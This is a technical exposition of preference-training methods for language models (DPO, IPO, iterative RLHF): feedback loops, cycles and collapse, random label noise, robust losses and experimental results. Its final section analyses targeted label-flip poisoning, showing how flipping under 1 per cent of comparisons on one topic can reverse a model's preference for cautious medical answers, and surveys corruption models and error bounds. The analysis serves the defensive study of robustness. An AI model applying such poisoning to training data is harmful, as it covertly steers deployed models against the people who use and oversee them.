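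Their theory does not explain this asymmetry. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the DPO solution is proportional to π_ref (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), which depends as strongly on π_l as on π_w. For example, suppose the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and the chosen responses are A half the time and B half the time. If A makes up 10 per cent of the rejected responses and B 40 per cent, the policy prefers A by 4 to 1. Swapping only those two shares reverses the preference. The case for concentrating on chosen responses therefore depends on the experiments, which cover one starting model and use a reward model to define quality.

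The source of the rejected responses may matter more than their quality. Pan and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the rejected responses with responses from the model under training. The win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent when the chosen responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent when the chosen responses were low-quality.

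## Do small differences grow when the model generates its own training data?

Many developers train in rounds. The current model generates new responses, people or a reward model compare them, and the model is then trained on those comparisons. Chen and colleagues note that developers also periodically replace the reference policy with a more recent model. A quirk in one round's model then affects both the next round's data and the reference policy that the KL penalty keeps the next model close to.

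### A loop with two controls

Chen and colleagues describe this loop for IPO. In each round, the compared responses come from

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0,

where π_t is the current policy, π_0 is a fixed source of responses and λ is the share of on-policy sampling. The reference policy is a mixture controlled by ρ, the degree of refresh. At ρ = 0 it never changes, and at ρ = 1 the current policy replaces it every round. (The paper writes α for ρ.) With unlimited labels and exact training, the next policy is

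π_next(y) = π_t(y)^ρ π_ref(y)^(1−ρ) exp(w(y)/β) / Z,

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ_t.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.5 + a. Let π_0 and the original reference policy be uniform. If the current policy is also uniform, every response wins half its comparisons and the update changes nothing. We then need to check whether a policy that starts slightly off uniform returns to uniform.

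Take fully on-policy sampling (λ = 1) and a fixed reference (ρ = 0), and write the three probabilities as 1/3 + e₁, 1/3 + e₂ and 1/3 + e₃. Response 1's average win probability is then 0.5 + a(e₂ − e₃), and the other two follow the same pattern. Close to the uniform policy, exponentiating and normalising multiplies small differences by 1/3, so the new deviations are

(a/3β)(e₂ − e₃), (a/3β)(e₃ − e₁), (a/3β)(e₁ − e₂).

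The vector (e₂ − e₃, e₃ − e₁, e₁ − e₂) is perpendicular to the old deviation and √3 times as long. Each round therefore rotates the deviation by 90° and multiplies its length by a/(√3β). The deviation shrinks towards zero if β exceeds a/√3, which is 0.173 for a = 0.3.

At β = 0.1, it triples every two rounds instead. Starting from probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the policy gives a probability of about 0.84 to response 3 after nine rounds, to response 2 after ten and to response 1 after eleven. Each new most likely response is the one that beats the previous one. A second developer starts from 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so no probability differs from the first developer's by more than one percentage point. The second developer gets the same sequence shifted by one place, so after nine rounds their model's most likely response is response 1 instead of response 3.

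Refreshing the reference carries over a fraction ρ of the old deviation. The carried-over part is at right angles to the new part, so by Pythagoras the growth factor per round is

√(ρ² + λ²a²/(3β²)).

Chen and colleagues prove that the uniform policy is unstable when this exceeds 1, which agrees with the derivation above. Here is the factor for a = 0.3 and λ = 1:

| β | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
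| 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

With full refresh, the factor exceeds 1 for every β if some of the sampling is on-policy. A larger β only slows the growth. At β = 1, the deviation takes about 47 rounds to double, far more than the two or three rounds in the language-model experiments described below.

Local instability shows only that the policy moves away from uniform, but when ρ is below 1, it also cannot settle anywhere else because uniform is the only fixed point. At any fixed point, log π would equal a constant plus a positive multiple of each response's average win probability against π. A policy wins exactly half its contests against itself, so the average of these win probabilities is the same whether responses are weighted by π or equally. The average of log π would therefore also have to be the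 same under both weightings. But weighting by π gives a higher average of log π unless π is uniform, so any fixed point must be uniform.

For any preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single policy from every starting point if

ρ + λ‖A‖/(2β) < 1,

where A is the preference matrix with ½ subtracted from every entry and ‖A‖ is the most by which A can stretch a vector. In the cyclic example ‖A‖ = √3a, so with a = 0.3, λ = 1 and ρ = 0 the theorem requires β above 0.260. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At β = 0.2, the formula still brings the policy back to uniform from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. For larger sets of responses the guarantee becomes very demanding. Without knowledge of the preferences, a developer has to allow for ‖A‖ as large as (K − 1)/2 with K responses, and 100 responses would then need β above 24.75.

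DPO cycles more easily than IPO. Its Bradley–Terry fit turns a small difference in win probability into a reward difference four times as large, so with a fixed reference and on-policy sampling the threshold for β is 4a/√3, or 0.693 for a = 0.3. At β = 0.1, a cycle destabilises DPO if each response beats the next 54.4 per cent of the time, but destabilises IPO only at 67 per cent or more. The paper's convergence guarantee is also much weaker for DPO, and in the three-response example with half the sampling on-policy it requires β to be above 72 at the very least.

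### Preferences that follow a ranking

Now suppose there are only two responses and people prefer the first 60 per cent of the time. Its average win probability is 0.1 higher than the other's, whatever the sampling distribution. With β = 0.1, each IPO update therefore adds 1 to the log-odds supplied by the reference policy. If the reference starts out uniform, the first response has these probabilities:

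| Degree of refresh ρ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.984 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1 |

For ρ below 1, the log-odds converge to (p − ½)/(β(1 − ρ)), where p is the preference probability. Refreshing the reference therefore has the same long-run effect as reducing β to β(1 − ρ), and it magnifies the effect of label errors on the log-odds by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). If one developer measures p as 0.49 and another as 0.51, their models give the first response 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of the time with a fixed reference. At ρ = 0.9, these become 27 and 73 per cent.

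The same thing happens to exact RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next round, T rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/T. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best response's probability rises from 0.665 after one round to 0.993 after five.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the mechanism. A DPO gradient step raises a response's probability when its actual win rate in the data is higher than the win rate its implicit reward predicts. With a fixed reference, the rise stops once the two rates match. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every implicit reward to zero and every predicted win rate to one half, so the probability of any response that wins more than half its comparisons starts to rise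 again. This result applies most directly when each response has its own score. In a language model, the probabilities of similar responses change together, and Kim and colleagues saw the probabilities of many winning responses fall after a step on the whole dataset.

They also solve a case in which the developer wants collapse. An answer is a number, its reward is minus the squared distance from the right answer, and the policy is a bell curve with variance σ₀². If the data cover all answers and the reference is replaced every round, then after t rounds the policy's average error and its variance are both multiplied by β/(β + 2tσ₀²). With β and σ₀² both 1, ten rounds reduce each to 1/21 of its starting value. In the limit, the policy loses all its variety and converges on the right answer. If the labels favoured a wrong number, it would converge on that number instead, because the original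 reference would no longer have any influence.

Chen and colleagues prove a general collapse theorem for IPO when preferences follow a strict ranking and responses further apart in the ranking have results at least as one-sided. With full refresh, the policy ends up putting all its probability on the top response. With partial refresh, the theorem states that the top response's eventual probability is at least

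1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2β(1 − ρ))) − 1),

where δ is the smallest gap in average win probability between neighbours in the ranking, counting only the off-policy share of the comparisons.

Two details of this bound need correcting. The factor λ does not follow from the update rule, which already includes λ in the sampling distribution. In the two-response example, the policy concentrates just as much with no on-policy sampling. The bound also omits the reference policy, although the proof includes it until the last step. With the same 60–40 preference, λ = 0.5, ρ = 0, β = 0.005 and a reference that gives the better response a probability of one in a billion, the theorem's lower bound on that response's probability is 0.91, but the policy gives it 0.33. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of reference hardly matters in the long run holds under full refresh, but under partial refresh the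 reference's log-odds carry over in full to the limit. The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds for reference policies that do not favour worse responses.

### Simulations on rated responses

To test the dynamics on more realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of 35,331 responses rated on several qualities. They took four responses per prompt, picked a quality at random for each pair and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. They then iterated the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Judging each pair on a different quality makes cycles more likely, so these counts are a poor guide to how often cycles occur in real annotators' preferences.

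With cyclic preferences, the policy fluctuated more on average as ρ or λ/β increased, though results varied greatly between matrices. With ranked preferences, increasing either one drove the policy's entropy towards zero. In one cyclic example, the policy converged at ρ = 0.45 and λ/β = 0.4, but the paper reports lasting oscillations after ρ rose to 0.9 or λ/β to 8. The result for ρ = 0.9 is puzzling because, at that setting, the printed update rule shrinks small deviations from any fixed point by at least about 5 per cent per round for any four-response matrix, so oscillations near a fixed point should fade.

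### Retraining on chosen outputs

A similar drift can occur without a preference loss. Suppose a model generates two responses, people keep the one they prefer, and the developer retrains the model to imitate the kept responses. If people prefer response A to B 60 per cent of the time and A makes up a share q of the outputs, its share after the next round is q[1 + 0.2(1 − q)]. A share of 0.5 grows to 0.55 after one round, 0.74 after five and 0.89 after ten.

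Ferbach and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that curation of this kind implicitly optimises a fixed preference signal. This can amplify biases, but mixing in real data stabilises the process. In the example, if 10 per cent of each round's training data is real and evenly split between A and B, A's share levels off at 0.79.

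*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports this drift in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Over repeated rounds, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. Adding real data to the training data moved the model's output back towards the original mix, but a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from malicious curation.

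People's preferences may also change in response to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses this case and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as risks. It proposes an algorithm that chooses the composition of the real data and their share of the training mix. The experiments use CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so they provide little evidence about how users of current assistants would respond.

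### What the new data are good for

Developers accept these risks because labelling new responses can correct mistakes that a fixed dataset would not reveal. In an earlier example, the reward model overrated a response C that the reference policy produced once in a thousand times, and training then raised C's probability to 84 per cent. That increases the share of pairs containing C and a different response from about one in 500 to about one in four, so the next round of honest labels would quickly reveal the error.

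The choice of pairs also affects how fast DPO learns. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference is fixed and each response has its own score. They measure error as the gap between the true and implicit reward differences. With uniformly random pairs and exact gradients, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T, or 0.07 after five steps. Their sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs that match a response with a high implicit reward to one with a low implicit reward. Its error bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), or about 0.0000002 after five steps.

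The mixture works because it samples pairs with widely separated rewards more often. The sigmoid is flatter for those pairs, so an error of a given size produces a weaker training signal, and the extra sampling compensates. With noisy gradients, the error shrinks only to a level proportional to the noise. Under these assumptions, the sampler affects how fast training converges but not which policy it converges to, and generating pairs from the current model does not cause cycles or collapse.

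In Kim and colleagues' bell-curve model, comparing an ordinary sample with the best of K samples helps more when the policy is further from the right answer. As K grows, the curvature of the loss (which helps gradient descent) tends to (1 + d²)/2 times its value with two ordinary samples, where d is the policy's distance from the right answer in standard deviations. The curvature is therefore five times as large at d = 3, but half as large once the policy is centred on the right answer.

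Experiments on language models favour online data, at least over a few rounds. Shi, Zhou and Du trained for three rounds on two sets of prompts. A reward model labelled every pair and also judged the results. Ordinary DPO received newly labelled pairs each round too, but from the reference policy, so the comparison isolates the source of the responses. These are the win rates against the starting model on test prompts:

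| Source of the compared responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Their mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

Because the judge also supplied the labels, these figures cannot reveal whether the models learned to exploit its errors.

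Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, using a reward model to pick the best of the model's own responses as the winner. After one round, the model beat one trained with DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs in 52.7 per cent of comparisons. A second round, with new winners and an updated reference model, raised this to 58.6 per cent. The model had also trained for longer by then, so the new responses may not account for all of the gain.

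Shi, Zhou and Du also provide some direct evidence on whether small differences grow, because they repeated the second and third rounds of their experiments with three seeds. On Iterative-Prompt, the spread in average test reward between seeds rose from 0.013 to 0.315 when both responses came from the current policy, and from 0.017 to 0.319 with the mixed sampler. It stayed about the same when both came from the reference policy (0.065 and 0.053). But on Safe-RLHF, the spread fell slightly for both the current policy and the mixed sampler. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, and two rounds are too few to tell whether the growth on Iterative-Prompt would have continued.

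## What do random labelling mistakes do, and can they be corrected?

An annotator who means to choose response A sometimes clicks on B. The well-off and poor annotators in the college example had reasons for their choices, but a slip isn't evidence of anyone's preferences, so an ideal update would ignore it. In the random-flip model, every label has the same probability ε, called the flip rate, of being reversed.

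### Mistakes look like disagreement

Suppose A beats B in 80 per cent of recorded comparisons. This could happen if 80 per cent of people prefer A and no labels are wrong, if everyone prefers A and a fifth of the labels are wrong, or if 87.5 per cent prefer A and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With an even reference policy and β = 1, the RLHF target would give A a probability of 0.8, 1 or 0.875 respectively.

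An anonymous split like this cannot separate mistakes from disagreement, however many people label the pair, because two strangers would agree 68 per cent of the time in all three cases. Asking the same person twice helps if preferences are stable, because people who never make mistakes always repeat their answer, while people who make mistakes a fifth of the time repeat it only 68 per cent of the time. But if people's preferences waver from moment to moment, as in the derivation of the Bradley–Terry model, they also change their answers without making a mistake.

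Published figures for labelling mistakes mostly measure disagreement. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected rates from work from 2023 and 2024, counting a label as noisy if it contradicts a trusted judgement such as an expert's. The rates were 19 to 37 per cent for crowd workers, 15 to about 41 per cent for language models acting as annotators, and 21 to 37 per cent for reward models. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), people and a large language model disagreed on 161 of 861 pairs of everyday plans, or 18.7 per cent. If the two had the same preferences and made mistakes independently at the same rate, that rate would be only about 10 per cent, because a mistake by either one alone causes a disagreement.

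Even that may be too high. Gao and colleagues also simulated annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, treating a large reward model's scores as the true rewards. When those scores are used as they are, the annotators choose the lower-scoring response in 20 to 25 per cent of pairs of summaries and 25 to 30 per cent of pairs of chat responses. These annotators make no random mistakes. They often choose the lower-scoring response because the two rewards are close, and DPO and RLHF already allow for this.

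### A 10 per cent flip rate in the three-response example

If people prefer one response to another with probability p, flips change the recorded probability to

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Random flips produce labels that no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model, even if people's preferences follow it exactly. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives a probability of 0.731 that people prefer A to B, the same for B to C, and 0.881 for A to C. A flip rate of 10 per cent lowers these probabilities to 0.685 and 0.805. The log-odds fall from 1 to 0.776 for A over B and for B over C, and from 2 to 1.416 for A over C. To fit the model, the log-odds for A over C would have to be twice 0.776, or 1.552.

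Once the model fails, the probabilities DPO learns depend on which pairs annotators compared. At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, DPO gives A a probability of 0.598 if the data contain only neighbouring pairs. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C and the few others are evenly split, it gives A 0.576. Both are well below the correct 0.665, so here the flattening lowers A's probability more than the choice of pairs changes it.

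The choice of pairs matters more when preferences are strong. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the recorded log-odds stay below log 9, or about 2.2, however large the true difference in reward. With rewards of 8, 4 and 0, the recorded log-odds are 2.05 for each neighbouring pair and 2.19 for the outer pair. The correct probability for A is 0.982, but DPO gives 0.873 when trained on neighbouring pairs and 0.692 when trained mostly on outer pairs.

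Random flips do less harm to IPO. They multiply the difference between each win probability and one half by 1 − 2ε, and with unlimited data IPO's solution depends on those differences only through their ratio to β. A constant flip rate therefore has the same effect as raising β to β/(1 − 2ε), or from 1 to 1.25 in this case, and retuning β removes that effect entirely. Kallus's method, which learns the link function from the data, could also handle a constant flip rate, because p̃ still increases with the difference in reward.

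### Correcting the loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. Let h be the implicit reward of the response the annotator meant to choose, minus that of the other response. Without flips, DPO's loss on the pair is ℓ(h) = −log σ(h). A flip swaps the two responses, which changes the sign of h. We want a corrected loss, ℓ̂, whose average over flips equals the clean loss:

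(1 − ε) ℓ̂(h) + ε ℓ̂(−h) = ℓ(h).

The same must hold with h and −h exchanged:

(1 − ε) ℓ̂(−h) + ε ℓ̂(h) = ℓ(−h).

Multiply the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̂(−h) cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

ℓ̂(h) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(h) − ε ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the robust DPO loss, the only loss that satisfies both equations, so it is unbiased if ε is known and below one half. At ε = 0.1, it is 1.125 times the ordinary loss for the recorded order minus 0.125 times the loss for the reverse order. If a pair's recorded win share is q, the corrected loss fits a preference of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the example, this turns 0.685 back into 0.731 and 0.805 back into 0.881, so the log-odds add up again and the choice of pairs no longer matters.

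This robust method reacts more strongly to each label than DPO does. Because ℓ(−h) − ℓ(h) = h, the corrected loss equals ℓ(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε). Its gradient pushes the recorded winner up and the loser down with a weight of σ(−h) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is DPO's weight plus a constant. The extra push undoes the flattening on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, is an older heuristic that treats each recorded win as a win with probability 1 − ε and a loss with probability ε. It subtracts ε from DPO's weight. The table gives the weights at ε = 0.1, with h now measured from the recorded winner to the recorded loser:

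| Loss | Model contradicts the label (h = −3) | Model is undecided (h = 0) | Model agrees (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Robust DPO | 1.078 | 0.625 | 0.172 |
| Label smoothing | 0.853 | 0.400 | −0.053 |
| Likelihood of the flipped label | 0.262 | 0.400 | 0.042 |

The last row comes from maximising the actual probability of the recorded label, (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h). With unlimited data and a policy class that contains the target, this loss also recovers the true preferences, even though its average differs from the clean DPO loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set it aside because of that difference. The loss largely discounts labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. However, it is not convex in h, so early errors about which labels are mistakes can persist through training.

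Robust DPO has its own problem when each pair has only one label. The recorded win share is then 1, so the formula gives an impossible target preference of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The loss on that pair keeps falling without limit as h grows. DPO also pushes h upwards without limit, but its push gradually fades. Robust DPO therefore needs something else to restrain h, such as features shared across many pairs, a bound on the parameters or early stopping.

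### How much more data does the correction need?

If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the distance between a pair's preference probability and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The correction divides by the same factor, which restores the distance but also multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ε). Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, restoring the original precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Flip rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 require about 1.6, 6 and 25 times as many.

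These multiples apply to pairs on which people are split fairly evenly, where labels vary a lot even without mistakes. But if 95 per cent of people prefer the same response, a flip rate of 10 per cent raises the number of labels needed about fourfold. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance of their loss stays bounded, but they first multiply the loss by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks the signal as well as the variance.

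For log-linear policies and good coverage, they report a suboptimality gap of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), with d parameters and n comparisons. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, object that the earlier proof gives only a rate of n^(−1/4) in the general case. They prove that the same method achieves 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times the data instead of 16. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound is

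gap ≤ K B √κ × √(d/n) / [γ(1 − 2ε)].

K, B and γ have the same roles as in the earlier bound for pessimistic training, and κ is the largest relative condition number over the whole policy class. The bound requires all-policy coverage, and 1/γ grows exponentially with βB, from about 5 at βB = 1 to about 150 at βB = 5. The theorem therefore supports the rate and the factor for flips but is a poor guide to how many comparisons a developer should buy.

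Zhou and colleagues note that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) matches an earlier lower bound, so a better algorithm could not remove it. Their main interest is privacy. A developer can hide individual annotators' answers by deliberately flipping some labels, and then knows the flip rate ε exactly. At a privacy level of 1 on the usual scale, the flip rate is 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent, and training needs about 4.7 times as much data.

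### What if the flip rate is wrong?

When the mistakes are accidental, developers have to estimate ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and choose it by cross-validation in practice. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes e, the fitted preference is

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e).

Too low a guess leaves some of the flattening in place, and too high a guess exaggerates every preference. Here are the results for the three-response example with 10 per cent flips, all pairs equally common, unlimited data and β = 1:

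| Training | Probabilities of A, B, C | Shortfall in the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.585, 0.280, 0.134 | 0.017 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 5% | 0.620, 0.266, 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 10% | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 20% | 0.825, 0.149, 0.027 | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing at 10% | 0.528, 0.301, 0.171 | 0.050 |

Assuming twice the true error rate does more harm here than making no correction, so a cautious developer would guess low. Label smoothing also does worse than plain DPO, because it is equivalent to flipping the labels a second time. It can still help when there is little data, because it stops the policy from treating a few unanimous labels as certain.

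A single error rate may not describe the mistakes, because annotators probably slip more often when two responses are hard to tell apart. Suppose they flip 14 per cent of labels for each of the two neighbouring pairs but only 2 per cent for the outer pair, an average of 10 per cent. Correcting every pair at 10 per cent gives log-odds of 0.89 for neighbours and 3.10 for the outer pair, when the true values are 1 and 2. Without correction, the estimates would be 0.69 and 1.86. The correction improves the estimate for neighbours but makes the outer pair's much worse, and the neighbours' log-odds are further from summing to the outer pair's than before.

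In principle, a developer could estimate ε by finding the flip rate at which the corrected log-odds add up. This works in the original example, but it attributes every departure from the Bradley–Terry model to labelling mistakes. A safer check uses pairs with many labels. If people choose the same response in one of these pairs 97 per cent of the time, a constant flip rate cannot be much above 3 per cent.

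### Experiments with injected flips

Experiments that reverse labels on purpose give conflicting results on how fragile plain DPO is. Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels and scored the results, and they repeated each setting with five to ten seeds. Up to 30 per cent noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45 per cent noise, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

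The exact two-response solution has a similar shape. If everyone prefers the same response, β = 0.5 as in these experiments, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the better response a probability of 0.988 when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 0.941 at 20 per cent, 0.845 at 30, 0.692 at 40 and 0.5 at 50. The first flips lower the probability only slightly because it starts so close to 1.

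Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs, and found no significant difference at the same overall rate. Mistakes on close pairs should reduce reward less, but a narrow loss lowers the win rate as much as a wide one. Raising β did not help and sometimes hurt. This fits the theory, since flips already flatten the policy and a larger β flattens it further. Filtering out low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

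*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* makes DPO look more robust. It trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to write plans for everyday tasks, using about 60,000 comparisons. DPO's win rate against a larger model was 83.2 per cent with no labels flipped, and 83.0, 81.5 and 79.6 per cent with 10, 20 and 30 per cent flipped. The model won 47.7 per cent before preference training, so flipping 30 per cent of the labels removed only about a tenth of the gain. Each result comes from one seed.

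In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found larger relative losses on a public set of safety comparisons. They trained Pythia-2.8B. Before fine-tuning, the model had a win rate of 40.2 per cent and gave unsafe answers to 73.3 per cent of the test prompts, according to one of two safety classifiers. Their method, CompassDPO, partly reverses labels that the model strongly contradicts and limits the influence of pairs with a high loss. They also tested Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024).

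| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Label smoothing | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

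With 30 per cent of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell by only 2.4 points, less than in the planning experiment. But DPO had initially gained only four points, so it lost about 60 per cent of that gain. It also lost 74 per cent of its gain in safety. Part of the disagreement about DPO's fragility therefore comes from whether one measures the loss in points or as a share of the gain.

The planning and safety labels also differ in quality before anyone flips them. In the planning experiment, the same language model supplied the labels and judged the results, so no label started out wrong by the judge's standard. If 20 per cent of the safety labels already contradicted the judge, flipping 30 per cent of all the safety labels at random would raise the share that contradicted it to 38 per cent, close to where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses.

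Two choices in the planning experiment probably hide some of the damage. The model always produced its most probable next token, and random flips flatten preferences without changing their order. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives its most probable response would answer A with or without flips. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* also reports only the best of the last four checkpoints in each run, as rated by the judge. The flips may also have averaged out, because each pair compared a human-written plan with a model-written one, so the model could learn the same general lesson from many labels.

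The theory predicts that, with ample data, label smoothing will do worse than DPO. In the planning experiment it did, by about nine to ten points at every flip rate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to a mismatch between fitting preference probabilities closely and generating the single best answer.

The evidence for the robust methods is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that with 30 per cent of labels flipped, robust DPO lost about half its safety gain, while DPO lost 74 per cent, as we would expect if robust DPO partly corrects for the flips. But robust DPO's lead over DPO in win rate was no larger at 30 per cent flips than with none. CompassDPO's win rate was 15.7 points higher than DPO's without flips and 13.3 points higher at 30 per cent, so most of its advantage cannot come from handling the injected mistakes.

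On the three larger models in the same paper, with no injected flips, robust DPO had a higher win rate than DPO, which had a higher one than label smoothing. On Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 82.1, 69.2 and 59.5 per cent respectively. Robust DPO may have been correcting mistakes already in the data. But the three losses also rank in this order by how strongly they push the model towards the recorded preference, so a developer might get some of the same benefit from plain DPO with a smaller β or a higher learning rate.

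## How much damage can a small share of badly placed labels do?

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 comparisons includes 100 on one medical topic, and annotators preferred the cautious answer in 90 of them. If 1 per cent of all labels flip at random, the cautious answer still wins about 89 of the 100. But someone who chooses which labels to flip can make the cautious answer lose all 100 by flipping those 90, which are less than 1 per cent of the dataset.

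Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, cite several attacks that flip or add comparisons to steer a model towards behaviour the attacker has chosen. They note that flipping labels is a plausible threat because the attacker doesn't have to insert many new comparisons.

### Three models of corruption

The mildest model is the random flip from the previous section. A stronger one is Huber contamination, which comes from robust statistics. Each label comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary one with probability α. If people prefer a response with probability p, the recorded probability is

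(1 − α)p + αq,

where q can be anything from 0 to 1 and can differ from pair to pair. Random flips are the special case q = 1 − p. They always pull preferences towards one half, whereas contamination can push them either way. With α = 0.1, an evenly split pair stays at 0.5 under random flips but can end up anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 under contamination.

Huber contamination cannot concentrate on one topic, because it changes each recorded probability by at most α. In the medical example with α = 0.01, it would at worst lower the cautious answer's expected share of wins from 0.90 to 0.891.

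The strongest model of label corruption removes this limit and lets an adversary inspect the whole dataset, including the honest labels, before setting up to αn of the n labels however it likes. This is the case in which changing 90 labels reverses the preference on the medical topic. No training loss can repair that from the labels alone, because the dataset would look the same if people really did prefer the incautious answer.

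### The part that more data cannot remove

Zhou and colleagues, whose bound for random flips appeared in the previous section, also analyse adversarial label corruption. They reduce both RLHF and DPO to logistic regression. In RLHF, if rewards are linear in fixed features, the probability of a label is σ(w · x), where x is the difference between the two responses' features and w is the vector of reward weights. DPO with a log-linear policy has the same form, with β(θ − θ_ref) in place of w, so a bound on the error in the estimated weights covers both methods.

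Part of that error is sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n, as it does with clean labels. The rest comes from the adversary and does not shrink as the dataset grows, because the adversary's share of the labels stays at α.

The adversary's part of the error depends on coverage. Suppose only a share s of the comparisons carries information about some feature. An adversary who puts all its changes in those comparisons can move the recorded win share by α/s, and can reverse it completely if s is no larger than α. Uniform coverage rules out thinly measured features by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ to be at least some ξ > 0. The adversary's part of the error is then at most proportional to α/ξ.

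When coverage is not uniform, Zhou and colleagues measure the error on the compared pairs themselves, so a rarely measured feature contributes less to the error. In the example, the root-mean-square error is about √s × α/s, or α/√s. It is largest when s = α, where it equals √α. The final bound multiplies √α by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied an adversary who can change features as well as labels. Zhou and colleagues convert those results to the simpler setting used here and find that the damage grows as α^(1/4) if the data cover the comparison policy, and almost in proportion to α under uniform coverage. At α = 0.01, α^(1/4) is 0.32 and √α is 0.1, but the comparison is uneven because changing only labels is a weaker attack.

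Zhou and colleagues also found an error in the earlier proof for uniform coverage, which treats 1/4 as the smallest possible value of p(1 − p) when it is the largest. Correcting this adds the same factor of 1/γ as in the earlier bounds, where γ is the true smallest value.

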